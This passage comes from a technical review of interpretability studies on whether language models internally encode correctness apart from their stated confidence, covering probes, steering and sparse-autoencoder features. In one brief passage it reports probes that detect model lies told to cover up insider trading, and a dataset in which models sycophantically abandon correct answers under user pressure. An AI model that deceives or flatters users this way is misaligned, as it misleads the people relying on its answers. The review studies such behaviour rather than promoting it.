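Similar changes at the final colon of the prompt, where the model begins its rating, took effect later, at layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the signal passes from the line break to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier ones. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps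 because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The line break therefore stores confidence information, but other tokens probably do too.

The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the hidden state contains an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But a hidden state has thousands of entries and may also record topic or difficulty, which token probabilities reflect less well. Changing the hidden state just before the answer had no effect on the rating, which is evidence against an explanation based on the question alone.

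The line break played the same role in Qwen2.5-7B and on mathematics and MMLU questions. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, disrupting that one position had little effect because the signal was spread over the reasoning text. These results limit what we can conclude from Miao and Ungar's cosines, which compare the two signals at the end of the prompt, because confidence in a particular answer seems to form after the model writes that answer.

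### Whether a model will stand by its answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its later decision to commit to an answer or abstain. In the first stage, the model answers a question and then, in a separate call, rates its confidence in the answer, using either one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. These prompts do not mention a later decision. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user receives it, or abstains with "I don't know".

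Kumaran measured how well the rating separated correct answers from wrong ones, and committed answers from withheld ones. The same two AUCs for token probability serve as a comparison. Here that means the probability of the chosen option after an adjustment for overconfidence. The table gives the results for the verbal labels on a four-option version of SimpleQA, with models that answered without step-by-step reasoning:

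| Model | Stated confidence, AUC for correctness | Stated confidence, AUC for decision | Token probability, AUC for correctness | Token probability, AUC for decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Kumaran also tested these models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Over both sets, the AUC for the decision exceeded the AUC for correctness by a median of 0.13 with labels and 0.20 with numbers. For token probability the median difference was 0.02, although on SimpleQA the difference was 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. When four reasoning models were tested on four question sets, the labels predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations.

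The standard prompt for the decision warned the model that some questions had no correct option. Removing the warning cut the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o withheld from 72% to 35%, but stated confidence still predicted withholding better than correctness. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no relation between numerical confidence and passing on a question. Their models were much smaller and mostly answered open questions, which may explain the disagreement.

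The same data suggest how stated confidence would rank conflict cases, if the decision to commit stands in for self-judgement. The decision explained 11–48% of the variation in the labels with correctness held fixed, while correctness explained at most 5% with the decision held fixed. Unless the two effects interact strongly, wrong answers the model commits to get higher ratings on average than correct answers it withholds. Lu found the same order for the correctness directions in hidden states.

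These results could arise without a separate commitment signal. If a model's rating is a noisy estimate of its chance of being right, and the model abstains when that estimate is low, the rating will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing from the labels whatever token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUC 0.49). Kumaran argues that if the rating were a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither.

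That argument holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. An error in the estimate itself affects both. For example, a model that mistakes a familiar name for the right answer will rate the answer highly and also stand by it, so the remainder will predict the decision and not correctness, as Kumaran found. The test therefore shows that stated confidence and commitment share something that token probability lacks, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

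The decision seems to be largely settled before the model has to make it. At the token just after the answer, a linear probe of Gemma 4's hidden states predicted the later decision with an AUC of 0.94, while a correctness probe reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Gemma 3's AUCs after the answer were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

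Part of the difference between decision and correctness was to be expected. These models answered without randomness, so the decision depends only on the model and the prompt, and a perfect probe could predict it every time. Correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned. The cosine between the two probes in Gemma 4 was −0.01, again what unrelated directions would give.

Kumaran also used steering to change whether the model answered or abstained. In Gemma 4, the directions for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran took the part of the stated-confidence direction orthogonal to the token-probability direction and added it just before the decision. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld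 only 15% of its answers without steering. The vectors came from correct answers alone, so they do not simply separate correct answers from wrong ones.

This is good evidence that a direction linked to stated confidence can influence commitment in Gemma 4. The answer was already fixed at that stage, so the experiment could not show any effect on correctness. In Gemma 3, the two confidence directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, and Kumaran did not try to steer them separately. So even two measures of confidence can be harder to tell apart in one model than in another.

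### How much more a probe reveals

On factual questions, probes predict correctness modestly better than stated confidence does. Kumaran's correctness probes reached 0.66 and 0.64 on SimpleQA, where stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.56. Token probability did nearly as well as the probes, at 0.66 and 0.62, without training on hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites an earlier experiment by Cacioli in which probes had AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

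Stated confidence does not always predict correctness so poorly. For the Gemma 3 trivia answers that Kumaran and colleagues studied, its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability. In reasoning models, it predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset they could compare. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.54 for token probability. But a single token's probability is a weak baseline for these models, because they resolve much of their uncertainty before giving the final answer.

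Calibration error can make the gap between a probe and the model's stated confidence look much larger, because a probe can have low calibration error without separating correct answers from wrong ones. A probe trained on correctness labels learns the overall success rate, but the model's stated confidence isn't adjusted to match that rate.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) compares probes with stated confidence in forecasting experiments. The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. Sarfati and colleagues fitted probes to hidden states pooled over the model's whole reasoning text, and the probes had a much lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. The result also held for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. For each of these,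 they trained a probe on 11,835 forecasts and tested it on 2,960.

In forecasting, the probe could be estimating how strong the evidence is. For example, forecasts were most accurate when the right answer appeared in the prompt, and a probe could detect this. Its signal would then be a better-founded form of confidence rather than a truth signal. The probe is unlikely to be detecting a stored truth, because the model has to predict events it has not learned about.

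Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles from the prompt to see what each contributed. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed without a corresponding change in the written reasoning. The size of the behaviour change had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's activity, but only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. These results show that the hidden states reveal influences on a forecast that the written reasoning leaves out, but they do not show whether the forecast is right.

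The largest gap comes from corrupted arithmetic. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026), Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk gave models problems of two to four steps with an earlier step already answered. In 900 of 1,400 examples, they replaced a correct earlier answer with a wrong one, such as a result ten times too large. A linear probe separated corrupted examples from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants. When the models had to state their confidence in a fixed format, they used only two values, and their answers were about equally likely to be wrong at either value.

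The probe and the ratings measured different things, though. The probe detected an error in the earlier text, which a model can sometimes overcome. Goel and colleagues also tested whether the same probe could predict which corrupted examples led to a wrong final answer on problems the model could otherwise solve, and it performed near chance. A detector that gives almost every corrupted example a high score can't rank them well, and a probe trained directly on final failures might do better.

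Goel and colleagues also intervened when the probe detected an error. With Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled several continuations and kept the one with the least error-like hidden state, which corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. Telling the model to check its work, or having it redo the earlier step, made correct answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones.

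## Correctness against output uncertainty

Output uncertainty is a natural benchmark for a correctness probe because it comes directly from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, whereas measuring self-judgement or stated confidence requires asking the model a further question. Hidden states predicted correctness about as well as output uncertainty did in recent experiments on models' own answers, and far better in experiments on answers that researchers had prepared in advance. But the size of that advantage depends heavily on the questions, and the probes lose much of their accuracy when the model writes the answers itself.

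### Certain and wrong, unsure and right

Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to the options of two multiple-choice questions:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Entropy | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 bits | B |
| Question 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.94 bits | A |

The model answers A to both questions. Its entropy is near zero on the first, where A is wrong, and close to the maximum of 2 bits on the second, where A is right.

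Even a perfectly calibrated model gives answers like these. It would get 94 of 100 questions like the first right, and 34 of 100 like the second. Of the 200 answers, 40 would be either certain but wrong (6) or unsure but correct (34), yet entropy would still separate correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83. Confident errors are therefore not evidence that a model has a separate signal for truth. Such evidence would require something in the hidden states that distinguishes the 6 certain but wrong answers from the 94 that are certain and correct.

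### Sorting features by correctness and entropy

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few active parts out of a very large set. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder turns the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state into 32,768 feature activations $z_j$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the hidden state as

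$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the fixed direction that belongs to feature $j$. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. The resulting features are more likely than single entries of the hidden state to match something a person can name.

The experiment used the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, half of them to find features and half to check the results. Patel and colleagues computed the entropy over the four options for each question. They called the quarter with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the rest. Two comparisons followed:

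- Uncertain correct answers against confident correct ones. Correctness is the same in both groups, so a difference in a feature's activation points to uncertainty.
- Confident wrong answers against confident correct ones. Confidence is similar in both groups, so a difference points to error.

A feature passed a comparison if it was significantly more active (p < 0.05) on the uncertain or the wrong answers. The counts cover all layers:

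| Feature is more active on | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answers only ("uncertainty features") | 700 | 7,766 |
| Wrong answers only ("incorrectness features") | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both ("confounded features") | 102 | 934 |

The strongest uncertainty features differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations, whereas no feature in the other two categories reached 0.8. The study's design explains part of this contrast. The uncertain and confident groups are the two extremes of the entropy distribution, and the last layers largely determine entropy, so some features in those layers are bound to separate the groups almost completely.

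### What suppressing the features did

Patel and colleagues then set the activations of chosen features to zero at the last token and removed the corresponding part of the hidden state. The effects differed between the three categories.

Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.7 points. Only some of the features that Patel and colleagues call essential are needed for accuracy. Of the 160 they tested in Llama, 63 could be suppressed individually without lowering accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together hardly changed accuracy but cut entropy by nearly half.

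Incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy, which changed by an average of 0.03 points across 137 features in Llama and 0.01 points across 195 features in Gemma.

In Llama, 55 of the 102 confounded features passed a screening test, meaning that suppressing the feature by itself lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. Suppressing all 55 at once raised accuracy on the held-out questions from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy by 75%. Suppressing the 39 Gemma features that passed raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and cut entropy by 47%. Suppressing random features that passed the same test had very little effect in either model.

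Patel and colleagues conclude that the confounded features harm the model's output. But the gain in accuracy was small compared with the fall in entropy. After the intervention, Llama still got 37% of the questions wrong while being far more certain on average, so it probably gave many more confident wrong answers. Suppressing the 86 features that passed a screen based on entropy alone cut entropy by about as much, but lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

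These results are good evidence that a model's uncertainty can change a great deal while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Independent control also requires an intervention that changes accuracy without changing uncertainty, and the incorrectness features did not provide one.

### Why the incorrectness features are in doubt

An incorrectness feature passed the comparison for wrong answers and failed the one for uncertain answers. A failed test can mean that there is no difference or that the groups were too small to show one. To see how much the labels depend on the entropy cutoff, Patel and colleagues repeated the classification with all questions, split at the median entropy. Only 7.5% of Llama's 255 incorrectness features (about 19) kept their label, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded. In Gemma, 16.4% kept it. The confounded features were more stable: 90% kept their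 label in Llama and 63% in Gemma.

Patel and colleagues argue that the strict cut picks out the purest incorrectness features, so the lack of any effect is a property of the signal itself. Another possible explanation is that the features passed the cut by chance. The team acknowledges testing thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, 10,000 features with no connection to correctness would produce about 250 false hits in the required direction, almost as many as Llama's total. Suppressing such features would have no effect, and they would not predict correctness on new questions. Classifiers that used the incorrectness features did stay near chance at every layer.

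Suppressing a real error signal could have no effect. The model may encode that an answer is wrong without using that information to choose an option. Several features may also carry the same information, in which case removing one would change nothing. Patel and colleagues suppressed the incorrectness features one at a time but the confounded ones 55 at a time, so the two results are not directly comparable. They also point out that features with no effect on multiple-choice questions might matter in longer answers.

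A classifier using just three of the confounded features, from layer 18, predicted correctness on the held-out questions with an AUC of 0.787. If Llama answered only when this classifier gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it would answer 53% of the questions and get 81% of those right. When Patel and colleagues instead offered Llama "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right.

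Output entropy had a slightly higher AUC of 0.805, however, so a cut-off on entropy should work at least about as well. The three features were chosen partly because they are more active on uncertain answers, so they may predict correctness only because they track entropy. Testing them on answers with nearly equal entropy would show whether they add anything. The classifier used only three features, so a probe on the full hidden state might do better.

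### Answers that researchers prepared in advance

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for hidden states. It uses "confidence" to mean the model's internal representation of correctness, so its "confidence direction" is what this report calls a correctness direction. The first version, from February 2026, covers nine models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The main dataset, TruthfulQA, supplies correct and incorrect answers to each question. Cho and colleagues gave the models these answers and fitted logistic-regression probes to the hidden state at the last token.

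The probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. On four of the models, Cho and colleagues compared them with token entropy, semantic entropy and self-judgement. These measures scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Cho and colleagues took this as a sign that the correctness signal exists inside the model but does not reach the output.

Small models are not the main cause of this gap. The probe beat the best of the three measures by 0.37 and 0.30 in the two larger models, compared with 0.24 in both GPT-2 models. Self-judgement also did poorly in the larger models, scoring 0.53 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Qwen2-7B. It scored 0.44 and 0.45 in the GPT-2 models, which have 124 and 355 million parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so their replies to a question about their own answers mean little.

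The choice of questions matters much more. In a revised version, Cho and colleagues compared self-judgement with a hidden-state score on four datasets, using Qwen2-7B:

| Dataset | Self-judgement, AUC | Hidden states, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

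The large gap appears only on TruthfulQA. On the other three datasets, self-judgement did nearly as well as the hidden states or slightly better, even though the hidden-state score used the best number of dimensions for each dataset. Cho and colleagues now attribute the gap to questions that invite confident mistakes and no longer present it as a general finding. Self-judgement also depends on the details of the test, since the same model scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA in the first comparison and 0.477 in the second.

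On TruthfulQA, the probe is clearly not detecting self-judgement as this question measures it. This does not show that it detects truth, because a correct answer to a misconception question often denies something that many people believe, and a probe could learn to recognise such denials. To control for style, Cho and colleagues tested the probe on answers with openings such as "To be precise" or "Simply put", and it still scored 0.926 on new questions. The control leaves the rest of each answer unchanged, so it cannot rule out a difference in how correct and incorrect answers are written.

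Prepared answers put entropy at a disadvantage. Entropy measured before the answer begins is the same for the correct and the incorrect answer to a question. If the test set has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, the AUC is therefore exactly 0.5, however well entropy predicts whether the model's own answers are correct. Token entropy scored 0.51 or 0.52 in all four models. Semantic entropy has a related problem because it describes the answers the model would give, not the prepared answer.

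*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, August 2026) used the same kind of design with three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). The data came from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.952, against 0.529 for entropy and 0.660 for self-judgement. Self-judgement varied widely, from 0.548 on FaithDial to 0.812 on HaluEval-Dialogue. These were base models, which may also be poor at answering questions about correctness.

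Both papers include a small test on answers the model produced itself, and scores fell sharply in both. On CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues' hidden-state score fell from 0.957 on prepared answers to 0.688 on the options Qwen2-7B chose. In Lee and colleagues' TruthfulQA pilot, a probe for prepared answers scored 0.943, but the mean-difference direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers Qwen2.5-7B wrote. That direction had a cosine of −0.095 with the corresponding direction for the model's own answers.

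One likely reason is that many prepared wrong answers are answers the model would never give. A probe can then succeed by detecting that an answer is implausible to the model. The model's own wrong answers are plausible to it by definition, so this cue is much weaker for them. This would also explain why self-judgement works so well on the prepared answers in SciQ and FEVER.

### How much of the signal lies along one direction

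Both papers describe the signal as simple. Lee and colleagues report that the hidden states of correct and wrong answers differ mainly by a mean shift, meaning that the two groups have similar shapes but different averages. An answer's position along the line between the averages was enough on its own to separate correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.834. When they removed that direction and fitted a new probe to what was left, the AUC fell to 0.499.

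The fall to chance looks like proof that the signal lies along one direction, but it follows from the mathematics of linear probes. Suppose that the training data contain $N_+$ correct answers and that, after the removal, both groups have the same average hidden state $\mu$. Consider a logistic regression with all its weights at zero, which gives every answer the same probability $p$, the overall share of correct answers. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights is

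$$\sum_i (p - y_i)\, h_i = N_+\mu - N_+\mu = 0.$$

The loss has its only minimum at zero weights, so the probe learns nothing, no matter how much information the remaining dimensions contain.

The full probe's AUC of 0.952 shows that those dimensions do help. As in the earlier two-number example, logistic regression probably moves away from the truth direction to cancel out unrelated features. Lee and colleagues tested a method that corrects the mean-difference direction using a stabilised estimate of how the entries of the hidden state vary together. It reached an AUC of 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which is good evidence that a linear probe is enough for prepared answers.

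Cho and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a probe needs. They added directions one at a time, each chosen to vary with the correctness labels as strongly as possible. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the AUC rose from 0.83 with one direction to 0.90 with five, then fell to 0.84 with 32. The AUC peaked at three to eight directions across all nine models, and at two to eight when they included two larger models.

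The fall after the peak indicates overfitting. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and later directions increasingly fit noise in the training data. The peak therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the model. In another of their experiments, a new probe still had an AUC of 0.75 in Qwen2-7B and 0.72 in Mistral-7B after they removed 32 probe directions in succession, which suggests that the signal is not confined to a few dimensions.

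Confidence would also produce a mean shift. In the additive model, the difference between the averages of correct and wrong answers combines a correctness shift with a self-judgement shift. Neither the number of dimensions nor the shape of the two groups can show how much each shift contributes.

### Steering with a correctness direction

Cho and colleagues also added the correctness direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered TruthfulQA questions. Without steering, 56% of the answers were wrong. The strongest steering one way raised this to 63%, and the strongest steering the other way lowered it to 52%. Their revised analysis reduces the range of error rates from 10.9 to 9.1 percentage points and adds five models, with ranges from 2.8 to 10.0 points. Random directions changed the error rate by at most about 3 points.

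Unlike the steering of stated confidence, this intervention changed the answers themselves. But the grading was crude. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones, so steering that changed only the vocabulary could have altered the score. When Cho and colleagues compared this grading method with a language model judge on 300 generated answers, the two often disagreed. The experiment also measured only errors, so it does not show whether the model became more or less certain.

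### Comparing attempts at the same problem

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, September 2026) made a fairer comparison, using six diffusion language models for writing code. Such a model starts with a sequence of masked positions and updates it over several rounds, so it can still change one part of a program after filling in another. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the available tests.

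Miglani and colleagues used programs that the models wrote themselves. They kept only problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt and calculated the AUC within each problem, so a probe cannot score well merely by detecting which problems are hard.

For DiffuCoder-7B, a difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.842. Token entropy, with its sign reversed so that more confident attempts rank higher, had an AUC of 0.838. A second confidence score, from a pass in which the researchers masked the program again, had an AUC of 0.798. They ran the same comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right like the other models in this report. The probe's AUC was 0.677 on that model, and the AUC for the program's log-probability was 0.703.

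These differences are too small to favour either signal. The DiffuCoder comparison contains only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the Qwen2.5-Coder comparison contains 448 attempts at 56 problems. Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's best layer using the same data they used for scoring, so the probe's reported AUCs are probably somewhat too high. They also warn that their uncertainty estimates are unreliable, and they do not claim that the probe and the output measures are equivalent.

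Miglani and colleagues tested whether the probe reacts to more than coding style by making small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". DiffuCoder's probe separated passing from failing versions with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. A broad difference in style is unlikely to explain this result, but confidence still might, because an edit that breaks a program may also introduce an improbable symbol.

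Steering did not improve the programs. DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 problems without steering, 14 when steered towards the passing direction and 5 when steered towards the failing one. Steering the whole program in random directions left the number at 14 or 15. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair code, since one failing program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. Cho and colleagues also found a stronger effect in the harmful direction, where steering raised the error rate by about 7 points, than in the helpful one, where it lowered the rate by only about 4.

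### How much signal remains

In these experiments, hidden states predicted the correctness of models' own answers little or no better than the best output measure did. The gain in AUC was −0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, +0.004 for DiffuCoder and −0.026 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The large gains all came from prepared answers. Lu's control for answer likelihood does not contradict this, because it showed that likelihood cannot explain the self-judgement result but did not show that a correctness direction predicts better than likelihood.

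Two scores with equal AUCs could contain different information. Suppose a probe and an entropy score both have an AUC of 0.84, with normally distributed noise. Adding the two scores would give an AUC of about 0.92 if their errors are independent, but the AUC would stay at 0.84 if they rank the attempts in the same order. Testing the combined score on new problems would show whether the probe adds information beyond the output probabilities.

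## How far a correctness direction carries over from one domain to another

If a model had a single general truth signal, a correctness probe trained on trivia could also work on medicine or arithmetic. Researchers disagree on whether such a signal exists. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on topics it had not seen, and Ying and colleagues cite two later results in favour of a shared signal. Bürger and colleagues attributed earlier failures on negated sentences to the truth signal having two dimensions instead of one. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. But Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, and concluded that models encode several notions of truth. The two sides report fairly similar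 transfer results and differ mainly in how they interpret them.

### Which domains transfer to which

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that different tasks have different correctness directions. They trained logistic-regression probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on the other six. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, at the token that ends the answer. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions: TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions. Transfer largely failed for biology questions (BioASQ) and for arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP).

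In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with multiple-choice answers that they supplied to the model. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the correct one, then averaged the differences. On new questions, they chose the option that scored highest along this direction. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they used a direction from ARC, a set of school science questions, instead of choosing the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

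| Test set | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU, biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU, world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| MMLU, chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

On TruthfulQA, a direction from TruthfulQA itself gained 38 to 45 points, so the ARC direction missed most of the available signal. Poor transfer only partly explains the losses on HellaSwag, because a direction from HellaSwag itself also did worse than output probability in Gemma and Llama, and gained only about 6 points in Qwen.

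The ARC direction did not help choose among answers that a model had written itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to pick one of five generated answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. They attribute this to the longer and more varied wording of generated answers. But both the subject and the source of the answers changed in this test, and Cho and colleagues had already found that scores fell sharply when they moved from prepared to generated answers within one dataset.

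Ying and colleagues call their middle position the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis: a model has some directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They wrote or adapted statements for five kinds of truth and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as what follows from "A implies B";
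- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story;
- ethical, such as whether telling a jury the correct information is acceptable.

A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. It also detected lies in some earlier tests in which models had a reason to deceive, such as to cover up insider trading.

The same probes had AUCs of only about 0.55 on two other datasets. In the sycophantic dataset, the model sometimes drops its original answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise suggests a different one. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers count true statements as lies because they break that instruction.

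### What the angles between probes can show

The title of Azizian and colleagues' paper refers to the cosines between their probes' weight vectors, most of which were below 0.5. They use "near-orthogonal" loosely to describe such pairs. Two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would be evidence that two probes have something in common. The cosines predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59, and explained about 35% of the variation.

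A second set of probes used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the entries with nonzero weights overlapped, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The low overlap may overstate how much the directions differ, because when several entries of the hidden state carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. Comparing probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would show how much of the mismatch this effect explains.

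Armstrong and colleagues compared directions from ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA in five models and found no cosine above about 0.31. They argue that these angles explain which transfers succeed, but their own results don't fit this explanation well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction gained 20.4 points on biology, while the biology direction itself gained nothing on biology. Each MMLU subject had only 10 to 30 questions for estimating a direction, so the biology direction may have been mostly noise, which would make its cosine with any other direction small.

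The weighted cosine, which accounts for how the hidden states vary, predicts transfer much better. For Ying and colleagues' probes, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly because it measures nearly the same thing as transfer AUC. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The target domain's own probe classified those data almost perfectly, so a transferred probe whose scores agree with that probe's must also have a high AUC. The weighted cosine makes poor transfer easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether the transferred signal was truth or confidence.

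### One probe for every domain

Training on several tasks might reveal a common direction that no single task reveals. Azizian and colleagues tested this by training on six datasets and testing on the seventh, and performance fell substantially on every held-out dataset. A larger classifier, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chose among them, did no better than the linear probe, even when the researchers used the target dataset to choose its settings.

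They also tried to rebuild the seventh task's probe from the other six, $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_6$. The new probe had to have the form

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i \theta_i,$$

and they used labelled examples from the seventh task to choose the six values of $\alpha$ and a constant. The result was worse than a probe trained on that task without restrictions. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the target direction lies outside the space of the other six.

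That conclusion is compatible with a common direction. Suppose that every task's probe is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and a task-specific direction of length 2, with all these directions at right angles to one another. Any two probes then have a cosine of 1/5 = 0.2. The average of six probes has a cosine of 0.77 with the shared direction but only 0.35 with the seventh probe. The rebuilt probe would miss the seventh task's specific direction.

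A probe trained on all seven datasets at once performed only slightly worse than the separate probes. This doesn't establish that the tasks share a correctness direction, because summing the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. If the tasks had no direction in common and each task's hidden states varied only along its own direction, the sum would still classify every task correctly.

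An unseen domain is a harder test for a probe, because a shared direction should work there but a sum of task-specific directions should not. Ying and colleagues found good transfer among five kinds of truth, which supports a shared signal. The failure on the datasets that Azizian and colleagues omitted from training suggests that the signal does not extend to every task, or that training on six datasets did not isolate it.

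Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains together, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted datasets. It did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset, and they take this as proof that a domain-general truth direction exists. But the probe was trained on examples from every domain in the test, so, as they acknowledge, it could be a sum of narrower directions.

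The labels in the inverted dataset are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe that detected literal truth would have an AUC near 0 there. Because every statement in that dataset has the same prompt, a constant shift caused by the prompt could not reverse the ranking of the probe's scores. A direction that works on both ordinary and inverted statements must therefore detect something other than literal truth, such as whether a statement does what the context calls for.

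### Telling general directions from specific ones

To isolate domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues first removed five general directions from the hidden states, along with directions shared by smaller groups of domains. The general directions classify statements from every domain. They then fitted probes to what was left, one domain at a time. The resulting directions were highly accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others.

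The researchers found directions between these extremes by erasing the information that predicts one kind of truth and then training new probes. Each new probe still classified its own domain perfectly but fell to chance on the erased domain, as the method is designed to ensure. It transferred to only some of the remaining domains, depending on what the researchers had erased.

This is good evidence that the domains overlap to different degrees, but it is less certain that the narrow directions represent truth. A language model generated most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious cues. For example, if false fictional statements tended to use certain wording, a probe that detected this wording would also do well on fiction and badly on every other domain.

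Steering gives some evidence that the domain-specific directions affect the model's answers. The test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering with the domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which favours directions from factual datasets.

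### Predicting success before the answer

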